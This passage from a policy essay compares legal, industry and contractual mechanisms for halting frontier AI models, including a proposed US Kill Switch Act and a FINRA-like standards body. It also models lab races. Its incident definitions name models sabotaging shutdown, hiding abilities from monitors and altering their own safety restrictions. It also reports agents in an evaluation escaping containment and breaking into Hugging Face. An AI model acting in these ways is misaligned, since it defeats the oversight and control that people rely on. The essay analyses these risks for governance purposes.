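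Companies must have the technical means to stop a model producing output, cut off users and shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American computer networks. The department would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving essential services to an older version. These options matter if hospitals or power companies depend on a model, because shutting it down suddenly could do more harm than the fault that prompted the shutdown.

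**What counts as an incident.** There are four kinds, and all exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- A model conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
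- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

The last category is very broad. Read literally, it includes an ordinary AI office assistant that misunderstands its instructions and does the wrong task. The list is also too narrow in one respect, because an official can act only after an incident. Even a convincing test showing that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would not be enough.

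The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, decides whether to issue the order. The Secretary must first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but doesn't need their agreement. The bill sets no standard of evidence and does not require a technical evaluation, though the order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, warn its users as far as it can and confirm that it has complied, which the department then checks. The Secretary must report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require the Secretary to publish the reasons for the order.

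A company that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, and up to $2 million a day for other violations. The department must give notice and offer a hearing before imposing either fine. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $183 million a day, so a lab might find it cheaper to pay the larger fine than to withdraw its main product. However, the attorney general could ask a federal court to enforce the order, and few companies would defy a court.

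**Appeals.** The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The order stays in force throughout. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, and the bill does not require it to wait for the Secretary's answer. These appeal rights are much better than the negotiations that Anthropic had to rely on in June. But the first appeal goes to the person who made the decision, and the bill sets no deadline for the court, so a short halt could end before any judge rules on it.

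The bill has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which may improve its chances, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### How the Act would have applied in July

The published text of Lieu's bill is dated 13 July 2026, eight days before OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in. The drafters therefore probably did not have the break-in in mind, so it is a fair test of the bill.

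OpenAI is clearly large enough to come under the bill, but the research prototype may not be covered. The three conditions for coverage all refer to the same technology, and OpenAI had never offered the prototype to anyone or earned money from it. A court could decide that OpenAI's commercial models already brought it under the bill, and that an order could reach any large system it ran. It could also decide that the bill applied only to commercial services and did not cover unreleased models. The same uncertainty applies to a model still in training, which has no customers or revenue yet.

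The bill's exclusion of testing is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI said the break-in "occurred during an internal evaluation" that prompted its models to attempt advanced hacking. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the government could argue that the environment stopped being controlled once the agents reached the internet. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. OpenAI would have the stronger argument, because a badly contained test is still a structured one.

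Some exclusion is necessary because labs deliberately provoke bad behaviour to study it, and they would have a reason to test less if each instance counted as an incident. Congress could keep the exclusion but close most of the gap by applying it only while a test's effects stay inside the test environment.

Officials could not fix the problem themselves, because Lieu's bill does not let the department redefine an incident. Roll Call, however, describes CISA as deciding which incidents count. The department could add unreleased models, because the bill tells it to update its definitions of the companies and technology covered.

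Even with clear authority, the department would have struggled to act in time. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so its report would not have been due until 4 August, and it had halted the research model by then. A 24-hour deadline would help in a similar case, but only once the lab knew what was happening.

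Perez found a similar pattern in records of harmful AI incidents. In cases of economic or social harm where somebody could have stopped the system but didn't, the obstacle was usually a lack of legal or institutional authority. With AI agents and physical harm, it was usually a lack of technical ability to stop the system. The bill's requirement for working shutdown controls may therefore prove more useful than the power it gives the government to order their use.

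### The proposals of November 2026

Two other federal proposals have appeared since. One is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released in outline on 19 November. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, the outline would require frontier labs to have safety frameworks and report incidents, and would give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

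That trigger is better than the Kill Switch Act's in one way, because a danger can be serious and immediate before anyone is harmed. But Bureau of AI, which writes for companies' risk managers, objects that neither this outline nor California's plan specifies what evidence would show such a danger. A law should specify this, even if an outline doesn't have to, because officials would otherwise have to choose their own stop threshold during an emergency, and fear of blame could push them to set it too low.

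The revised FRONTIER Act would create an Office of AI Security, require labs to report more kinds of incidents and guarantee approved outside reviewers a place inside the labs. The changes Bureau of AI describes include no emergency power to halt a model. They would mainly give the government better evidence, so the two proposals could complement each other.

The revised bill reportedly adds civil penalties for near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but didn't. This could backfire if labs are penalized for having a near miss rather than for hiding one, because their staff would have a reason not to look too closely.

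California's recommendations of 18 November go further than either federal proposal. They call for an authority that could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, state safety standards, and independent testing during training, development and deployment. They also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which would let the state limit a lab's internal work before an emergency. Applying a cap would require measuring how much an AI model contributed to its successor. METR tried to measure this at Anthropic, but its estimate was very uncertain even with inside access.

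California is well placed to enforce a shutdown because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters there. It would have less control over a data centre in Texas, and a lab would probably challenge an order that applied there. Congress could also override California's law, although the sponsors of both federal proposals present them as minimum standards that states could add to.

None of this is law yet. California's governor-elect has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations, starting in January. They leave open whether a minister-like appointee or an independent commission would hold the shutdown power.

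### The United Kingdom

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion on the same day as California. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety and makes recommendations on each. One gap, headed "Power to stop", is that nobody has the power to restrict or halt the deployment of a dangerous model. The committee lists weak controls on training, containment and internal use as a separate gap.

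Britain's AI Security Institute has some of the best technical staff of any government, but it is not a regulator. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, or that anyone will act when it disagrees with a company about safety. In September, for example, Anthropic refused to submit a model.

The committee wrote that decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", rather than with experts. It makes sense for the government to set the general limit on risk. But the American dispute with Anthropic showed why it is less reassuring if a minister would also decide whether a particular company had exceeded that limit.

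A British power to halt AI development would also have limited reach, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. Ministers could keep a model away from British users, but they could not stop companies from training it abroad.

The British government has been reluctant to legislate. At the Labour Party's conference in September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary data centres and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model. A lawyer quoted in the same article called this an overstatement. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but no official can order it to stop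 on safety grounds. The owners might also settle for money, which would not reduce the danger.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, sounded more worried on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) calls on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham told MPs that day that people must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene, and that independent experts, possibly embedded in the labs, should check how developers manage risk (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). He did not say who should be able to intervene, and he presented the principles as the start of an international conversation ahead of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The government has therefore accepted much of the committee's reasoning without committing to a British power to halt AI.

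### The powers compared

The table shows how each measure stood in early December 2026.

| Measure and status | Who could order a halt | Stage it reaches | Trigger | Evidence needed | Appeal | Free of ministers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | Models on the market; internal models disputed | Breach of the rules or serious risk | Enough to make the measure necessary and appropriate | EU courts | Of national ministers, but the Commission is political |
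| Executive Order 14,409 (in force) | Nobody | None | None | None | None | No stop power |
| SB 53 (in force) | Nobody | Reports cover internal use and release | None | None | None | No stop power |
| AI Kill Switch Act (introduced) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Mainly commercial models | An incident outside testing | The Secretary's finding; no standard set | The Secretary, then a federal court | No |
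| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Federal government; official not settled | Frontier models; details not settled | Serious and immediate danger | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| FRONTIER Act (revised proposal) | No emergency power described | Reviewers inside labs | None for a halt | None for a halt | None for a halt | No stop power described |
| California recommendations (not yet a bill) | State authority, not settled | Training to release | Emergency | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
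| UK committee report (recommendation) | Government, accountable to Parliament | Deployment | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Probably not |

The Commission holds the only power to halt AI that is already in force. That power is weakest during training and internal use, where the most serious incident of 2026 began. California's plan would cover those stages most clearly, but it is one of the least developed.

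The Kill Switch Act would give the power to a member of the president's cabinet, so it would not prevent the kind of political pressure that Anthropic suspected in 2026, although it would give a lab a clearer route to court. Congress might try to protect the decision by giving it to an agency whose head had a fixed term, as Rasser proposes. But in 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not shield the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the president, and the same would probably apply to an AI agency with one director. The agency's funding and its duty to publish findings could still give it some independence, but the president could replace a director who refused to halt a lab or insisted on halting one.

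## Oversight bodies created by industry or by contract

Congress used to have another way to shield an agency from the president, which was to put several commissioners in charge and let the president dismiss them only for good cause. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, writes that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, as would a new AI regulator. Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reports that by November the government's testing centre had no leader and was moving closer to the White House.

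Some people want a private body to hold the power to halt AI development because they distrust both the labs and the president. Others doubt that government officials have the necessary skill. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the risks of highly capable models or judging the labs' safeguards.

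A private body can halt a lab only if the lab has agreed to obey it, or if a law makes obedience a condition of doing business. It also needs access to the lab's work, income the lab can't cut off, and a way to penalize disobedience. In the earlier example, a lab that expected to gain 7.5 by continuing at a 5 percent risk would obey an order to halt only if the penalty for defying it exceeded 7.5.

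### How FINRA gets its power

Most proposals for a private body copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit that oversees American brokers. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, fines those that break the rules and can suspend or expel them. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a broker that FINRA expels has to leave the business. The Cato Institute (2026) calls membership "practically indispensable" for most brokers.

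The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and reviews its punishments. Brokers pay for FINRA, but public governors must outnumber industry representatives on its board, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

FINRA is private, but brokers fear it because Congress made membership compulsory. It also has roughly 3,000 member firms and can do without any one of them. A body with three labs as members would depend heavily on each.

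Even FINRA can't always stop a firm at once. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred it from expelling the broker Alpine Securities until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The ruling was preliminary, but it reflects a constitutional principle that a private body may not use government power without an agency's supervision. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a private stop authority in order to avoid the president. To bind labs that don't volunteer, a private body would probably need a federal supervisor, which would answer to the president.

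### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Google had adopted the FINRA structure in a policy framework the month before (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). The labs would fund the body and submit models up to 30 days before release for it to test for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. They would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, no lab could deploy a frontier model in the United States without passing them, according to a passage SiliconANGLE quotes from the proposal. The body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry if dangers mounted, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

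The July proposal would eventually have created a veto over release in the United States. The Trump administration considered a similar plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Accounts differ on who would have supervised the body. Fortune (2026) names the SEC, the only federal agency with explicit authority from Congress to delegate powers to such bodies, while Gadinis says the body would have reported to a Treasury official.

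According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, a draft executive order then stalled after the heads of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed the idea. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published nine days later, reports that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Nobody had reported a launch by early December.

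According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It would also work out how labs should carry out the safety promises they have already made. The working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself. Some members thought the government's testing centre lacked the resources to do all the testing. The people under discussion included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, for a leadership role and Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, for scientific adviser, but the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

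So far the plan has few of the features that make FINRA powerful. Its standards would be voluntary, according to Now Finance's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, and no public agency would supervise it. Stan reports that the labs have not set out its enforcement powers. Even if it could expel a lab, that lab could keep training and selling models. The labs would presumably fund it, as in Hassabis's proposal. The experts writing for the Council on Foreign Relations would let industry pay for shared testing tools but not for deciding what counts as safe.

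The Authority could still be useful. OpenAI defended its limits on embedded evaluators partly by saying that no standards exist yet for this work, and a common standard would remove that excuse. But Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, is probably right that self-regulation can be only part of the answer.

### Licensed private overseers

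*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license several private bodies, and that each lab may choose one to oversee it. In return, a lab that shows it meets a heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. They would oversee the whole company, including models it uses only internally, so their oversight could cover earlier stages than a pre-release test does.

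A lab that fails to meet the standard can keep working, but it does not get the protection and so risks being sued. The private body has no power to order a halt.

The reward also weakens one of the lab's own reasons for caution. Suppose that, with the protection, the lab in the earlier example would lose 20 instead of 40 if a customer used its model to cause a disaster. The lab's stop threshold for that kind of risk would rise from 20 percent (10/50) to 33 percent (10/30). The private body would have to be strict enough to make up for the lab's reduced caution. The protection would not cover an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, which no customer caused.

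California's Senate Bill 813 uses some of the same ideas. Its sponsor is Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the proposal. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill, describes a new state commission that would write two levels of standard, a lower one for compliance with state law and a higher one for systems that substantially exceed the law's requirements. A state agency would designate the most expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", which could certify that a system meets the higher standard.

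A lab would gain a mark of quality that might win over customers or insurers. The analysis mentions no protection from lawsuits. The bill also would not make a lab liable merely for failing a standard, so its strictest penalties fall on auditors, who could lose their registration for misleading reports or conflicts of interest. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7, and it was before the Assembly in July. It depended on a companion bill to register auditors. In mid-September Gadinis wrote that California had just registered the inspectors but they still lacked a written standard to inspect against.

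The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, would make verification compulsory for large frontier developers. They would have to hire a licensed verifier twice a year and give it unredacted records. The government's testing centre would license the verifiers and could refer problems to the attorney general, but neither the verifiers nor the centre would gain the power to halt a model.

### A stop written into a contract

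Unlike these plans, *Who Can Say No?* would let someone outside the lab stop specific actions without waiting for a new law. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose adding this power to the contracts that give embedded evaluators access. The evaluators would take a concern first to a named senior person at the lab, then to the board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. One named person would hold the power to stop an action. That person would not report to the lab's chief executive, and the lab could not dismiss them.

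The contract would list the actions that this person could halt:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power;
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability;
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, meaning a closed test environment.

The list is short enough for a lab to know what it is agreeing to, but it leaves gaps. It covers starting a training run but not halting one already under way. The list might have worked better in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI believed its agents were in a closed environment, but after staff saw them on the internet in May, the holder could have argued that the tests were no longer running in one.

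A pooled fund would pay the evaluators. No contributor could supply more than 20 percent of the independent body's money, so it would need at least five contributors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together could provide at most 60 percent, and under the proposal, large investors would contribute too. If one lab left in anger, the body would lose no more than a fifth of its income. Its five to seven members would serve three-year terms, and only the other members could remove one.

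The independent body is the least developed part of the design. The outline describes a panel that would judge labs' published answers about who controls their decisions, but would not inspect models or have the power to stop anything. Elsewhere, the proposal calls for the independent body to decide whether an emergency stop should continue, which would require technical staff and much faster decisions. The proposal leaves those rules to a later stage.

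| Design | Must labs join? | Who supervises the overseer? | What happens to a lab that fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA (for brokers) | Yes, by law | The SEC | A fine, suspension or expulsion from the business |
| Hassabis's proposal | Not at first; later, to release in the United States | The US government | No US release once testing is compulsory |
| Standards Authority | No | No public agency | Not settled |
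| Ball's private governance | No | The government that licenses it | No protection from lawsuits over misuse |
| California's SB 813 | No | A state agency | No certificate; no liability for that alone |
| Contractual stop | Only if they sign | The independent body | The holder can halt the listed actions |

### Shopping for a lenient overseer

When a lab can choose among overseers, it has a reason to pick the mildest. Credit ratings are the usual example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many shaky mortgage securities received top grades, as Lorica (2026) recalls in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*. Public regulators can compete for business too. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched its bank's regulator to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that relied on fees from the institutions it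 oversaw. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished the office.

A lab that shops among overseers may get a dangerous model approved even if every overseer is honest. Suppose five overseers each have a 10 percent chance of approving such a model by mistake, and their mistakes are independent. A lab that can ask all five has a 41 percent chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.9⁵). The chance would be smaller if the overseers all relied on the same tests and so made the same mistakes.

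Ball replies that competition lets the public discover which kind of oversight works, and that the government oversees the private bodies to prevent a race to the bottom. This is reasonable for ordinary faults, which soon make it clear which overseers were lax, but less convincing for rare disasters, because a lenient overseer might look as good as a strict one for years. Assigning overseers at random, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment, would keep several bodies operating but take the choice away from the lab. A rule that one overseer's refusal binds the others would also help.

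A single body avoids this kind of shopping, but the labs founding the Standards Authority would get much the same advantage by writing the standards themselves. Labs could also shop among stock exchanges. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) describes proposed rules that would require annual independent examinations of companies' AI safeguards, but a lab that disliked the rules could list its shares on another exchange.

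### Leaving when the stop binds

A lab may agree to oversight while its models are harmless and leave when an overseer tries to stop a valuable one. The same time inconsistency weakened the labs' own promises. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a contract "binds least when it matters most", because a lab could withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country.

One proposal is to make it expensive for a lab to leave its oversight body. Investors, insurers, cloud companies and customers could refuse to deal with a lab that had no outside supervision. For a lab that rents most of its computers, those losses might outweigh the gain from continuing development. Google owns its data centres and has other income, so the same threats would affect it less.

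The contract could also require a lab to give a year's notice before leaving, so that it could not escape a stop already in force by withdrawing. A court might order a lab that broke the contract to comply, or it might only award money, and American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum meant as a penalty. OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware are probably harder to escape than a private contract, because the other parties are state officials.

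Labs would also be less tempted to leave if their rivals were under the same rules. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest that the stops take effect only after a set number of labs have signed, as some treaties do. This protects the first lab to sign, but it gives every lab a reason to wait for the others. Antitrust law may also limit what the labs can agree to.

### Shutting out small labs

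Large labs can afford oversight much more easily than small ones. If a full review cost $20 million a year, it would take about 0.03 percent of revenue at a lab earning at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, but 20 percent at a company with annual revenue of $100 million. Steele warns against a system that benefits a few incumbents at the public's expense, and 李 reports that some in the industry fear the Standards Authority could become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models.

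Defenders of these designs reasonably answer that rules can apply only above a certain level of capability and that small developers can share the cost of supervision. Hassabis would give the open-source community seats on the board, and California's bill reserves a seat on its commission for a business with fewer than 100 workers. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that the labs being judged must not write the rules. The Standards Authority would break that condition, because a body its founders created would decide which models count as frontier.

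The Authority could also cover too few developers. Its planners did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, although the Authority could add them later if their models became capable enough. Any overseer would struggle to supervise an open model once its weights were public.

### Expertise and political control

The best practical argument for private bodies is that they can hire people the government can't. They need not follow federal pay scales, and they can recruit without waiting for Congress to create an agency. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026) makes the related argument that frontier AI moves faster than conventional federal rulemaking. But experts at the Council on Foreign Relations point out that a body without guaranteed access can evaluate only what labs let it see. They also warn that access to every lab's unreleased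 models would make such a body a leading target for spies.

Gadinis's case for resisting political control draws on accounting. In 1973 the profession set up a committee to write international standards, and for about 25 years it operated like a club. The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the members of its new board became full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and began drawing salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able only to veto appointments to the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

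This is encouraging evidence that a private body can become independent of the industry that created it, though it took pressure from a government agency. FINRA's history suggests that such a body can then lose its independence to the government. The Cato Institute describes how the SEC gradually took more control over the rules and decisions of the private regulators it supervised, sometimes through informal pressure. The institute considers some of that control justified because those regulators could fine firms and exclude them from the market.

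An AI body that only wrote standards could probably operate under loose government supervision, as the accounting board has. If it could also halt a lab that had never agreed to its authority, the courts would probably require much closer supervision, and the president would regain some of the control the private body was meant to avoid.

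## What halting one lab achieves while its rivals continue

Even if the planned Standards Authority could halt its members, developers outside it, such as Meta, would continue. Most proposals for a stop authority have a similar gap. A lab that halts alone falls behind its rivals, which is a reason to put all of them under one authority. Orders from an authority that covers only some labs might do little more than change which lab builds the dangerous model.

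How much halting one lab achieves depends on the kind of danger. If one lab's containment is faulty, as OpenAI's was in July 2026, halting that lab removes the danger even if every other lab keeps working. But if the danger is that anyone has a model that can, for example, design a pathogen, halting one lab only delays the danger until another lab builds such a model.

Rivals may also respond by taking more risk. Suppose five labs each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster this year, which makes the total risk 4.9 percent. Halting one lab reduces it to 3.9 percent. But if the other four each accept a risk of 1.25 percent for a chance to take the lead, the total returns to 4.9 percent.

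### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some ability, c, and chooses how much care to take, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (every precaution). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

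A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins safely, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ. The second team can overtake by being slightly more than Δ less careful than the leader, which gives it a safe victory with a probability of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the result is worth (1 − e)s to it. It therefore stays behind as long as the leader's care is no higher than

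s = Δ / e

With a gap of 0.3 between the teams and complete enmity (e = 1), the second team overtakes the leader if the leader's care level is above 0.3. At 0.3, the risk of disaster is 70 percent. If the enmity is 0.5, the risk falls to 40 percent, and if the enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution and stay ahead.

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the best two are then usually closer in ability. If abilities are random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and enmity is complete, the average risk is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Knowing each other's abilities also adds to the danger, because a close second can then tell exactly how little care it has to give up to win. Without that knowledge, a team can't tell whether being less careful would win it the race. If no team knows anyone's ability, even its own, the risk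 is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

The model also shows what an outside stop would change. Suppose three labs have abilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and enmity is complete.

| What the authority does | Gap between the best two labs still racing | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 70% |
| Halts the leader | 0.1 | 90% |
| Halts the second lab | 0.4 | 60% |
| Halts the third lab | 0.3 | 70% |
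| Requires every precaution from all three | Does not matter | 0% |

Halting the leader increases the risk here because the two labs behind it are almost level. If the labs' abilities were different, halting the leader could reduce the risk. Averaged over many random races between three or more labs, halting the leader doesn't change the risk, because the gap between second and third is on average the same as between first and second. An authority that can halt only one lab could therefore raise or lower the risk by doing so, at least in this model.

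A rule for all three labs works much better, and the leader gains the most. The leader's chance of a safe victory rises from 30 percent to 100 percent, because its rivals can no longer overtake it by being careless.

Some of the pressure is stronger in the model than in reality. In the model, the winner takes everything and care only slows a lab down, whereas real labs share a market and may win customers by being careful. Real halts are also temporary, so the size of the leader's advantage matters a great deal.

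### How much of a lead a halt costs

Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best model with published weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models. In October the research group Epoch AI had estimated the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

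Most of the halts of 2026 were much shorter than three months.

| Halt | Length | Share of a three-month lead | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order against Anthropic, June | 18 days | 20% | Use of two released models, but no training |
| OpenAI, August | 2 weeks | 15% | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release |
| OpenAI, September | Up to 11 days | 12% | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models |
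| Anthropic, announced in November | At least 6 weeks | At least 46% | Training of its next model |
| A six-month halt (hypothetical) | 6 months | 200% | All development |

These percentages are upper limits, because a halted lab rarely stops everything. If a six-week halt stops half of a lab's progress, the lab loses three weeks of its lead. Followers may also slow down when the leader does, because some of them train their models on a better model's outputs, a practice called distillation, and they can't do this with a model the leader withholds.

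Competition between the leading labs is much closer. In November Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released within about a week of each other, were roughly level. When labs are this close, even a two-week halt can put the leader behind. But the halted lab can catch up. Less than two months after its second halt, OpenAI drew level with Anthropic.

The gap between a lab and its rivals limits the benefits of a halt as well as its drawbacks. If a lab withholds a model because of its hacking ability, and a model that anyone can download will match it in six months, defenders have six months to repair their software. If the halt lasted a year, the lab would lose its lead and defenders would get no extra time. When the gap is only weeks, a halt by one lab protects almost nobody from that kind of danger.

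### What the labs ask for

Many people at the labs say they would slow down if the others did too. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warned that AI research could soon become automated and progress too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. It also said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research.

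The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but it doesn't call for a halt. One signatory, John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that labs should start designing these tools before the government gets involved.

On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for slower progress, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn a lot from them about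 what goes wrong.

The essay proposes three steps. Each lab would admit embedded evaluators, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to take only the first step on its own. The essay states that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His follow-up proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

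White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that OpenAI's Altman, xAI's Elon Musk and DeepMind's Hassabis supported the September plan. Hassabis thought parts of it needed rethinking. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent evaluators but said that a few entities must not control the technology. Parekh (2026) notes in *'All Together Now' in AI* that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the labs, disagreed.

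Critics see the plan as an attempt by Anthropic to protect its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which was winning the race, and that Anthropic will revise any part that gets in its way. Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy of leading the field in order to raise its standards also makes other labs race harder.

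Karpf is right that the plan would suit Anthropic, but that doesn't make it a bad plan. In the race model, a rule that binds everyone removes the danger and also helps the leader most. Anthropic's record is a better reason for doubt, because its current promise to delay lapses when a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic would be more convincing if it accepted a limit that somebody else set and that still applied after it had lost the lead.

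### Four ways to pause together

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett propose a way for labs to halt together. Whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities, its developer would stop training and deploying it and any similar models. The other developers would learn of the result, halt their own similar models, and restrict access to those they have already released. Nobody would publish related research. Work would resume after an investigation and new safeguards.

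If its rivals paused too, a lab would lose much less by admitting that it had found something dangerous. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of such a coordinated pause.

| Version | Who tests the models | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Labs or outsiders | Nobody; the public applies pressure | Each lab |
| Agreement between labs | An outside auditor | The other labs, through contractual penalties | The labs together |
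| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all the labs | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

The voluntary version is the easiest to start and the weakest. Alaga and Schuett warn that a single developer that stays out might cause severe harm on its own. The United States is currently closest to this version. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the leaders of six large American technology companies signed a voluntary accord that President Trump announced in early October.

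An agreement between labs would add penalties, but a lab could pay them and carry on. Alaga and Schuett doubt that labs would sign one. In a variation, each lab would make the commitment to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as a condition of membership.

"Coordinated Pausing" (2023) describes a mutual auditor as particularly promising because it seems both useful and achievable. One organisation would apply the same tests to every lab, and if one lab failed, all of them would halt. In the paper's view, only ARC Evals, now called METR, could do this at the time. METR now has access to both Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither has agreed to halt when METR tells it to.

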